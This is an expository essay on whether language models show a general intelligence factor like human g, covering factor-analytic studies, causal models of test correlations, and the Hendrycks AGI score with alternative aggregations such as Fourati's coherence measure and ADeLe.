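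The decline is much less certain. The average correlation for mid-2024 was .73. With seven models, an observed correlation of that size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to .96, so the drop from 92% to 80% could easily be chance. Krakauer argues that it reflects real divergence between models, because release dates vary little within each period. That accounts for release date, but not for the small samples or saturated benchmarks.

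The figure of 64% comes from only four models. Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, which destroys any real correlation, and one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance has an even larger effect with four models. Four unrelated tests would give a first component of roughly 60% on average, so the latest figure is barely distinguishable from the result expected with no general factor, though it is equally compatible with a strong one. Krakauer accepts that the apparent split into two factors is only suggestive.

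The paper also has some errors in its numbers:

- It gives the second component for the latest period as 1.88 out of a total of 4, or 47% of the variance, which is impossible if the first component takes 64%. The calculation inflated the value by a third, and the correct one is 1.41, or 35%.
- The text says that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose to 1.9, as evidence that a new dimension was opening up. A figure in the same paper gives 1.23 for all the models, and the published variances confirm the lower number.
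- It reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks. Six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, and 28 is the right number for the eight that the abstract mentions. Elsewhere it gives 15 pairs for five benchmarks, which have 10.
- It says that 42% of the possible scores were available, but 246 out of 546 is 45%.

The miscounted pairs and percentages do no harm to the argument. The other two errors exaggerate the evidence for a second dimension.

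Krakauer also claims that the general factor conceals trade-offs, so that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. The evidence is that most correlations between tests turn negative after the first component is removed, with an average of −.24. This is mostly a result of how the component is removed. When five tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to almost zero, so if some remainders are positive, others must be negative. This makes the average correlation about −.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs.

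A more informative finding is that MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate positively, as do GSM8K and HumanEval. The same two pairs have the highest correlations when Krakauer removes only the release-date trend. This is reasonable evidence of smaller factors beneath the general one, at least in these 19 models.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor changed direction when the model DeepSeek V3 joined the sample, a change the paper calls "the great rotation". The weights on the five benchmarks turned by 6.4 degrees, and the old and new weights would rank models almost identically. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the weights by 5.6 degrees, so most of the rotation depends on that one model.

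### How strong and how stable it is

The general factor predicts new models' benchmark scores well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the benchmark results of 27 models, using for each model only data from before its release and five of its own scores. Half of the predictions were within 4.8 percentage points of the actual score. A pattern specific to one generation of models would not have predicted later models' scores so well.

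The general factor is less stable when the set of benchmarks changes. Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to the five main benchmarks. Only nine models had scores on all six, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 62%. Programming and MMLU-Pro scores were almost uncorrelated, at .04. With so few models, nobody can tell whether the new test or the smaller sample caused the drop.

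Smaller components are even less stable. *BenchScope* (2026) examined the individual problems in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the first component explained only 16.5% of the variance. When the researchers split the models into different groups, only the first two components reappeared, and the rest depended on which models were in the group.

In broad samples of language models, one component or factor usually accounts for between half and four fifths of the variance in scores on capability benchmarks, including those for agents. Correcting for release date or model size weakens this factor but does not remove it. Uncorrected percentages are not comparable with the 40% to 50% found in people, because human scores are already adjusted for age. Kearns's corrected figure of 49% is close to the human range and Krakauer's 77% is far above it, so how models compare with people depends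 on the sample. There is some evidence for a second dimension that separates coding from mathematics, and very little evidence that the general factor has declined since 2024.

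## Whether a general factor is a cause or a summary

In most samples of language models, as in people, test scores produce a strong general factor. The factor may reflect one property that causes the scores on all the tests, or it may only summarise scores that correlate for many reasons. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If someone carries several cheap thermometers from place to place, the readings correlate because temperature causes all of them, and factor analysis would recover the temperature. An economic index summarises many related figures but does not cause any company to prosper.

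### The reification objection

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that people had reified g, meaning that they had treated an abstraction as a thing. One of his examples combined his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All five had risen over the previous ten years, so they would have a strong first principal component, but nobody would look for a single thing that caused it.

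The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a fuller version in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The argument runs as follows:

1. Factor analysis uses only the correlations between tests.
2. Whenever all those correlations are positive, it produces a general factor.
3. Very different causes can produce the same correlations.
4. A general factor is therefore not evidence that the correlations have a single cause.

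A large general factor is no better evidence of a common cause than a small one. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times. A single factor explained 47% of the variance on average, about as much as g explains in people's test scores. In his data on cars, the main factor correlates positively with price, weight, horsepower and almost everything else except fuel economy. The factor is a useful measure of a car's size, but size does not cause horsepower.

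In *What Went Wrong?* (1998), the philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and social outcomes. He argued that its methods, which are common in social science, cannot establish causes, and that better methods would yield no causal conclusions from the same data. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the objection to AI, where researchers who look for g also rely on factor analysis.

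Shalizi concludes that factor analysis cannot reveal whether intelligence has a single cause. This claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because such a cause may still exist. He compares factor analysis to a watch that has stopped at twelve, which gives no evidence of the time even if it is twelve o'clock.

Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, replied to Gould in 1982 that scientists routinely propose unseen things, such as genes and gravitation, to explain what they observe. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) cites John Carroll, whose work contributed to CHC theory, to support the view that it is hard to see what is wrong with reification. Jensen's argument is a good defence of proposing a single cause. But geneticists came to believe in genes because the theory correctly predicted the results of new breeding experiments, and g needs comparable evidence beyond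 the correlations among test scores.

Defenders of g as a cause have proposed that it comes from mental speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), accept that such properties play a major part in intelligence but report that psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single cause of g. They also point out that Jensen himself sometimes argued that g might not correspond to any single process.

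### Thomson's sampling model

The third step of the argument requires an example of different causes producing the same correlations, which the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson supplied during the First World War. He supposed that the mind contains very many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. In his model, each test draws on a random sample of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds in that sample. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

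Suppose there are N elements, each of which varies between people with a variance of 1. One test uses a proportion p1 of them and another uses p2. Because the elements are independent, their variances add up, so the two tests have variances of p1N and p2N. An element has a probability of p1 × p2 of belonging to both samples, so the tests share p1p2N elements on average. Only these shared elements contribute to the covariance, which is therefore also p1p2N. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

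r = p1p2N / √(p1N × p2N) = √(p1p2)

If a mind has 1,000 elements and each test uses half of them at random, two tests share about 250 elements and correlate at .5. The first component of ten such tests would account for (1 + 9 × .5) / 10, or 55%, of the variance. Yet the chance that all ten tests use a given element is only 1 in 1,024, so only about one element in the whole mind would be common to all of them.

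The model also reproduces the pattern that convinced Spearman, with √p1 and √p2 in place of the loadings on g. Spearman's loading of .96 for classics would mean that classics uses about 92% of the elements, and his .65 for music would mean that music uses about 42%.

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor explained 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test showed no sign that more factors were needed. Over a thousand repetitions with new random samples of abilities, the single factor explained 29% of the variance on average. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concluded that Spearman's model and a modern version of Thomson's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

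Thomson's model undermines one of the better arguments for g, which is that general factors from different test batteries correlate at .95 or more and so seem to measure the same thing. If each test uses a random half of Thomson's elements, the total scores of two 20-test batteries would also correlate at .95. Large batteries sample nearly the whole pool, so their totals agree even though the pool contains thousands of separate elements.

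Jensen and another defender of g, Hans Eysenck, raised three objections to the sampling model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few elements. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of widely shared elements should impair many. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. The model's vagueness is a more serious problem, because Thomson never specified what a bond was. Shalizi also admits that the model in its original form implies that one factor should explain the correlations completely, whereas real intelligence tests also show broad abilities.

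Tredoux makes a more basic complaint, that Thomson only cut general ability into pieces and called them bonds. The complaint has some merit, because in Thomson's model the sum of all a person's elements correlates with each test at √p, exactly as g would. The two theories differ about what would happen if someone changed part of the mind. On Thomson's theory, no single thing could be improved to raise every score, and strengthening a few elements would help only with the tests that use them.

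### Mutualism

Abilities could also be separate at first and become correlated because they help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of new words. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and borrow their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

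dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of one mental process, such as memory, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The first term describes growth without help, which speeds up, then slows down and stops at a limit, Kᵢ. The growth rate is aᵢ. The second term adds the help from every other process j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. People differ in their limits, but in the basic model Mᵢⱼ is the same for everyone.

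Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each process therefore ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes. The limits were uncorrelated, so nobody started with a general advantage, and every Mᵢⱼ was only .05. Solving the equation exactly for this case shows that each process ends up at (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05. Because the sum appears in all 16 results, any two processes correlate at .51, which matches the value of about .5 in the simulation.

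The researchers also ran a simulation without mutual help, in which the limits correlated at .5, as they might if one biological property affected them all. The correlations were almost the same, and a single-factor model fitted both sets of data. When all the interactions are equal, the mutualism model and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply identical correlations, so no number of test scores from adults could distinguish them. But people with the same high total would differ in how they got it. One might have started with an exceptional limit for memory and another with one for language.

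Studies that follow people over time can provide better evidence. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested adolescents and young adults twice. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The effects were small. Initial vocabulary accounted for 4.1% of the variation in reasoning gains, and initial reasoning for 2.1% of the variation in vocabulary gains. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Small effects are compatible with mutualism, which requires only weak interactions. But both studies were observational, so some other difference between participants could have produced the gains.

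### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) builds on Thomson's model by replacing his undefined elements with mental processes that psychologists already study. Some are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, which people use on a wide range of tests. Others are used for only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. No single process is necessary for every test. Because some processes are shared across domains and others only within one, the theory can account for broad abilities as well as a general factor.

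It also differs from Thomson's model in how the processes combine. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, treat each domain as a hurdle that a person has to clear separately. The probability of a correct answer is:

P = Π 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = Σ a(θ − b)

In the formula, θ is the person's ability on a process, b is the question's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak performers. The sum covers the processes within one domain, so strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another. Strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another, because the product covers the domains. For example, someone with a 50% chance of meeting a puzzle's executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting its spatial demands solves it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial ability would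 raise this only to 50%.

Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck on many different tests, which would explain why working memory correlates so strongly with general intelligence. Conway and colleagues concede that the theory does not yet specify what the executive processes are or how they relate. Until it does, a defender of g could reply that a small group of processes used in almost every test is not very different from a general ability.

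The four accounts make different predictions about interventions:

| Account | Why scores correlate | What improving one ability would do |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One property affects every test | Nothing for other abilities, unless the common property also improves |
| Sampling | Tests use overlapping elements | Help with tests that use the same elements |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow | Gradually improve other abilities |
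| Process overlap | Tests share executive and specialised processes | Help most where that process was the bottleneck |

Testing these predictions in people is slow and difficult, because researchers cannot raise the same child twice or double the size of a brain.

### Testing for causes in machines

AI developers can do the equivalent. They choose a model's size, its training data and how much computing power (compute) they use to train it, and they can train two models that differ in only one of these. All three are plausible common causes of benchmark scores, so the dispute should be easier to settle for machines.

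Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto took an early step in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They calculated principal components from the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, then compared the components with training compute. Within a family of models, meaning versions of different sizes built in the same way, the relation was close to a straight line:

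component score = α × log(compute) + β

Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds about the same amount to the score each time. But α and β differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Compute and the general factor are thus closely related but distinct, and compute alone does not determine a model's score.

Ruan and colleagues only observed existing models. Experimental evidence comes from Chinchilla, a model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2022. They used about as much compute as for an earlier model, Gopher, but made Chinchilla a quarter of the size and trained it on about four times as much data. This one decision about training improved many abilities at once. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, against 60% for Gopher, and did better on a wide range of other tasks.

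Language models therefore have more than one common cause of the kind that psychologists have sought in people. These causes act during training, so they do not show that a finished model contains a single general ability. Thomson's arithmetic shows that a common cause can have a small effect on each skill and still produce a strong correlation between tests. Suppose two tests each add up 1,000 small skills, with no skills in common. If the skills are independent, the tests do not correlate. If training gives every pair of skills a correlation of .01, the tests correlate at .91. A strong general factor could therefore come from thousands of separate skills that all improve slightly with better training.

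Later studies suggest that model size and release date are not the only common causes. The general factor weakened but did not disappear when Kearns controlled for size, or when Krakauer controlled for release date. The remainder could come from data quality, training methods or a shared mechanism inside the models.

Krakauer tried to distinguish a shared mechanism from the effects of a particular population of models by removing the general factor from two periods, 2023 to early 2024 and mid-2024, and comparing the remaining correlations between benchmarks. Four of six pairs kept the same sign, which Krakauer took as evidence of real trade-offs inside the models. But the samples were very small, and all four correlations were negative, which tends to happen when a general factor is removed, whether or not there are trade-offs. Even a perfectly stable pattern would not distinguish the two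 explanations, because developers who keep training on similar data would also produce one.

Experiments can also test mutualism. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with and without computer code in their data (*To Code, or Not To Code?*, 2024). Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to a relative 8.2%. Practice in one area evidently helped in another, as mutualism predicts. However, the experiment changed the data, and code may teach general habits, such as working step by step, that would improve reasoning directly rather than through programming skill.

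Jikai Jin and colleagues looked for causal relations among the abilities themselves in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). They analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and controlled for the base model, because many of the models were modified versions of the same one and a good base model raises all the scores of the models derived from it. They inferred a causal chain of three underlying capabilities: general problem-solving affects the ability to follow instructions, which affects mathematical reasoning.

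This goes beyond ordinary factor analysis because it implies a causal direction. If the chain is right, training a model to follow instructions should improve its mathematics, but training it in mathematics should not improve how well it follows instructions. The result assumes, among other things, that the relations are linear and that controlling for the base model removes the important shared influences. The names of the three capabilities are interpretations of patterns in six benchmarks. Training experiments in both directions would be more convincing than a better statistical fit.

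### When the cause matters

A general factor does not have to be a cause for many of its uses. A buyer who knows a model's scores on five benchmarks can estimate its score on a sixth, as long as the model resembles those used to calculate the correlations between benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos successfully predicted scores for new models this way without a theory of why the scores correlate. Shalizi accepts that IQ could predict college grades without being a cause of anything, and guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life better than IQ alone.

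A rise in an index does not show whether an intervention will improve performance on other tasks. Suppose an index is the average of five benchmark scores, all measured in standard deviations. One company trains its model on thousands of mathematics problems, which raises the mathematics score by one standard deviation and leaves the other four unchanged, so the index rises by 0.2. Another company gets the same rise by using more compute, which improves all five scores by 0.2. Someone who knows only the index would expect both models to have improved equally at a sixth task, such as legal research, but only the second model's scores give a reason to expect improvement there.

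The known correlations come mostly from language models trained on broad collections of text, and they may not hold for new kinds of model. A system trained only to prove theorems might be excellent at mathematics but unable to summarise a letter, and correlations among chatbots would not reveal this. The correlations should hold for the new system if they come from a mechanism that any capable system must have, but only for systems trained on similar data if they come from broad training data.

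How long a correlation will last therefore also depends on its cause. A forecaster who extends a trend in general capability must assume that developers will keep improving many abilities together, but need not believe in a machine version of g.

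## The borrowed list of human abilities and the single AGI score

Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped develop CHC theory. The paper adapts ten broad abilities from the theory and adds up an AI system's scores on them. This method does not need a general factor, either as a cause or as a summary, but it relies on two other assumptions. It assumes that the abilities psychologists found in people are sensible categories for machines, and that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

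### How the score works

By this definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so an AGI scores 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into smaller ones with their own tests and pass marks. For example:

- **Science** is worth two points. A model gets both if it earns the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for college credit, in two of physics, chemistry and biology.
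- **Induction** is worth four points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, described in words for two of the points and shown as pictures for the other two. Each version earns nothing below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th.
- **Story recall** is worth one point. The model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.
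- **Avoiding hallucinations**, or made-up facts, is worth four points. The model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, without searching the internet.
- **Speed** is worth ten points, one for each simple task that the model does at least as fast as an average well-educated adult.

Pass marks make the score change abruptly. A model gains nothing by cutting its hallucination rate from 60% to 6%, but it can gain four points by cutting the rate from 6% to 4%.

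Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy or has leaked into training data. Anyone can grade the answers, but two careful graders may reach different totals. The example questions are also in English and often about American life.

The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A model only has to match the average on the speed tests, but full marks in mathematics require competition algebra and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a college degree. Most graduates would presumably score below 100%, but nobody knows by how much, because the paper gives scores only for AI models.

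### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
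| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Its scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. It was still 43 points short of the maximum, and 22 of those were in the three kinds of memory.

The 57% score describes GPT-5, a model from 2025, and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects a later model, GPT-5.4, to beat 57% when it runs as an agent, especially on memory, but does not give a score.

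### Categories based on differences between people

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, which can only detect abilities that vary among the people tested. Almost every adult can recognise a chair, so adults' scores on a chair-recognition test would barely differ, and factor analysis would not find an ability behind them. A list of abilities made this way can leave out things that all people do well and machines do badly.

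The same limitation applies to factor analysis of AI models. The ADeLe Team, who developed another way of measuring AI, point out that a capability nearly all models share, or nearly all lack, explains no differences between them. If every model in a sample scored zero on long-term memory storage, for example, factor analysis would miss it, even though it may be the most important thing the models lack.

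Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding other tasks. Understanding other people's beliefs, planning, avoiding hallucinations and speaking naturally are together worth 10 points, and the paper does not match any of them to a narrow ability in CHC theory. These additions make the list more suitable for machines, but a century of research on people now supports only part of it.

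Psychologists dispute the CHC categories even as a description of human abilities. In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom object that the theory merges the work of researchers who disagreed about whether g exists. They also argue that independent analyses of IQ tests often find fewer broad abilities than the publishers report. Once analysts account for g, many of the broad scores have little reliable variance left, so they add little to the overall score for predicting school results or making diagnoses.

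Defenders reply that the categories keep reappearing. McGrew and colleagues, using a network analysis that did not assume a general factor, found that the tests in a leading American battery grouped into roughly the broad abilities of CHC theory. The ADeLe Team, who are not trying to defend CHC theory as a model for AI, also accept that the structure of human abilities is very stable over time. Both sides can be right about people, since abilities can be distinct and still correlate so strongly that separate scores have little practical use.

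The criticism from Canivez and Youngstrom is weaker for machines. A person's broad scores often add little information to the total, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, and its total of 57% shows neither result. Separate scores are therefore more useful for machines than for people, although they need not be scores on these ten abilities.

Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have very uneven, or "jagged", abilities, although the ADeLe Team call it inconsistent to believe both. Factor analysis compares models with one another, whereas jaggedness is relative to people. If every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at reading clocks, and better models were slightly better at both, a single factor would explain all the differences between models, but every model would still be jagged.

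### Memory and speed in machines

Working memory and long-term storage are separate in language models, perhaps more so than in people. A model can use whatever is in its context window, the text and other material it can process at one time. Henning explains in *Continual Learning* that a model in use cannot update its weights, the values it learned in training. Anything that drops out of the context window is lost unless other software saves it and puts it back. People constantly turn recent experiences into lasting memories, but GPT-5 has no equivalent process.

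Developers can partly substitute for long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into a long context window, or by having software search stored documents and insert the relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive to run and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information.

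Whether such substitutes should count depends on the purpose of the score. A psychologist would not allow a diary in a memory test, but an employer would not mind if an assistant kept one. The rules for the storage tests require a new session and ban external tools such as internet search, but they do not specify whether a model may reread its own notes. This could change the score by up to ten points, so an agent and the model inside it might get very different scores.

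Working memory is a less natural category for machines. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for remembering and rearranging text. GPT-5 lost all six of its missing points on sounds, images, video and combinations of these:

| Type of working memory | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sound | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Images and video | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Combined | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

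GPT-5's low mark for working memory appears to reflect difficulty with sound and vision more than difficulty holding information. Some weaknesses also lower the score more than once. GPT-4 lost ten points for visual processing, ten for auditory processing and eight for working memory because it could not handle images and sound. Grouping the tests by type of input would describe these two models more simply, though two models are too few to establish a general structure.

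Speed means something different for machines because it depends partly on their hardware, so DeepMind's list of ten faculties leaves it out. Models can also improve their accuracy by spending longer on a problem, so the same model may gain points for reasoning and lose them for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues count thinking time against the model in the speed tests and note that GPT-5 often takes a long time in its "thinking" mode.

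Existing factor analyses do not settle whether AI models' test scores form the same groups as people's. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four CHC abilities to their data and failed, but none of their 12 tests measured storage or speed. A better study would give these tests to many models with different designs and memory systems, then check how the scores group.

### Adding strengths and weaknesses together

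Even with the right categories, someone has to decide how to combine them. GPT-5's marks, as percentages of the maximum for each ability, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The published score is their arithmetic mean:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

The geometric mean multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

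With an arithmetic mean, full marks in mathematics can offset a zero in memory storage. A geometric mean prevents this because it multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score, though convenient, could mislead, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. They warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit it. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds the parts together.

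IQ tests add up subtest scores in the same way, but this causes less trouble because people's abilities are positively correlated. Someone with an average total rarely has top scores on half the subtests and zeros on the others. The correlation also makes the exact weights less important, since people who do well under one set of weights tend to do well under another.

Weights matter much more for a profile as uneven as GPT-5's. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not want to assume that abilities are as closely related in AI as in people. For example, fluid reasoning predicts people's scores on other tests well, but it may not do so for machines. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of the three memory abilities would lower GPT-5's score to 50%, while doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning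 instead would raise it to 66%.

The problem shrinks as the total approaches 100%. Perfect marks on nine abilities add up to 90%, so a system with a total of 95% must have at least half marks on every ability, and a system with 100% cannot have any weakness that the tests cover. Strengths therefore cannot offset weaknesses under the definition of AGI, but they can in the intermediate scores, which people use to describe progress.

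Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the score this way when they described AI as already halfway to AGI. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. The 95% target is much clearer than the halfway claim, because it rules out a system with no memory storage. A score of 57% doesn't show whether the remaining 43 points will be as easy to gain. An AI could also become dangerous long before it scored 100%, and Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds that might.

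### The coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to combine the ten marks. It uses a family of averages that includes both the arithmetic and the geometric mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten marks, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low marks even more. The coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. If all ten marks are equal, every mean is the same and there is no penalty.

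Fourati gives GPT-5 a coherence score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. Fourati calculated the GPT-5 score from a total of 58%; using the 57% in the table above gives about 23%. Fourati also lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 rather than 0, because the method replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula workable. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean but hardly change the coherence score.

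The range of p matters far more. For GPT-5, M(p) is close to zero for most negative values of p, so nearly half the range adds almost nothing. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%, and averaging from −3 to 1 would give about 12%. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a compromise between ignoring weaknesses and letting them dominate. That choice is sensible, but the 24% score depends on it, just as the 57% score depends on equal weights, and both are conventions.

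The coherence score is also extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. For example, if GPT-5 learned to reproduce short pieces of text after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it would gain one point for memory storage.

| Way of combining the marks | GPT-5 as published | With one storage point |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Coherence score | 23% | 48% |

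Remembering a phone number for two days would be useful, but it would not make a model twice as close to AGI. The coherence score gives too much weight to the first sign of a missing ability, although the arithmetic mean understates how much its absence matters.

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with benchmark scores. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. These scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% on the measure than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on another difficult benchmark, close to its 7% on the measure. This is weak support, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the designers made the questions, and easier puzzles would have made the arithmetic mean look like the better measure.

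Difficulty causes another problem when Fourati applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a coherence score of 67% against an arithmetic mean of 72%. On MathArena Apex, a benchmark of very hard contest mathematics, it scored 23.4%, and the other three models scored between 0.5% and 1.6%. Removing this single benchmark would raise GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from 11% to 28%. Most well-educated adults would also fail mathematics this hard, so a low score does not mean that a model lacks an essential part of general intelligence.

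Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability has not achieved some fraction of AGI. The coherence score is most useful alongside the arithmetic mean, because a large gap between them suggests a serious weakness that the mean does not show.

### Rating what each task demands

Whether a strength can offset a weakness depends on the task. A model that forgets everything between sessions can still solve a geometry problem, but it would make a poor personal assistant. A single AGI score that gives each ability a fixed weight therefore can't be right for both tasks.

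The ADeLe Team therefore start from the tasks. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") uses 18 scales for capabilities such as attention, comprehension, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts wrote a guide for each scale describing low and high demands, and the team use these guides to rate every test question on all 18 scales. A question about a drug dose might require a lot of medical knowledge and some arithmetic, but no understanding of other people's beliefs. One scale, volume, reflects how long the task would take a person.

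The team then give a model many rated questions and measure how often it succeeds at each level of demand. Its success rate usually falls as demand rises, and the point where it falls shows how strong the model is on that scale. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, the team compare its profile with the question's ratings.

This avoids two problems with factor analysis. A model's profile does not change when other models are added to or removed from the sample. A capability that every model lacks can still have a scale, because the ratings describe the questions rather than the differences between models.

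The team tested the predictions on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMA family and a family of small models based on DeepSeek-R1. They scored the predictions using AUROC, the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores .5 and perfect predictions score 1.

| Type of question | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
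|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | .82 | .78 | .88 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | .80 | .73 | .85 |

Predictions were almost as accurate on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the scales measure something that carries over between tasks. A single AGI score cannot be used to make predictions of this kind, because the prediction would be the same for every question.

AUROC measures how well the method ranks questions by the chance of success, not whether models succeed on 70% of the questions given a 70% chance. The strongest models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The team also argues that one-dimensional measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, predict less well, but that depends on what is being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted whole benchmark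 scores accurately with only two dimensions, whereas ADeLe predicts success on individual questions, where the differences between questions matter more.

Experts also based ADeLe's scales on existing psychological theories of cognition, but researchers can check these scales by using them to predict how models perform. If removing a scale does not make the predictions worse, the scale is unnecessary for those models and tasks. If a model keeps failing questions it should pass according to its profile, a scale may be missing. The team found that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers test them in this way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a set of scales in 2025 that instead relies on experts to assign levels to AI systems. The ADeLe Team consider this approach simpler but less robust.

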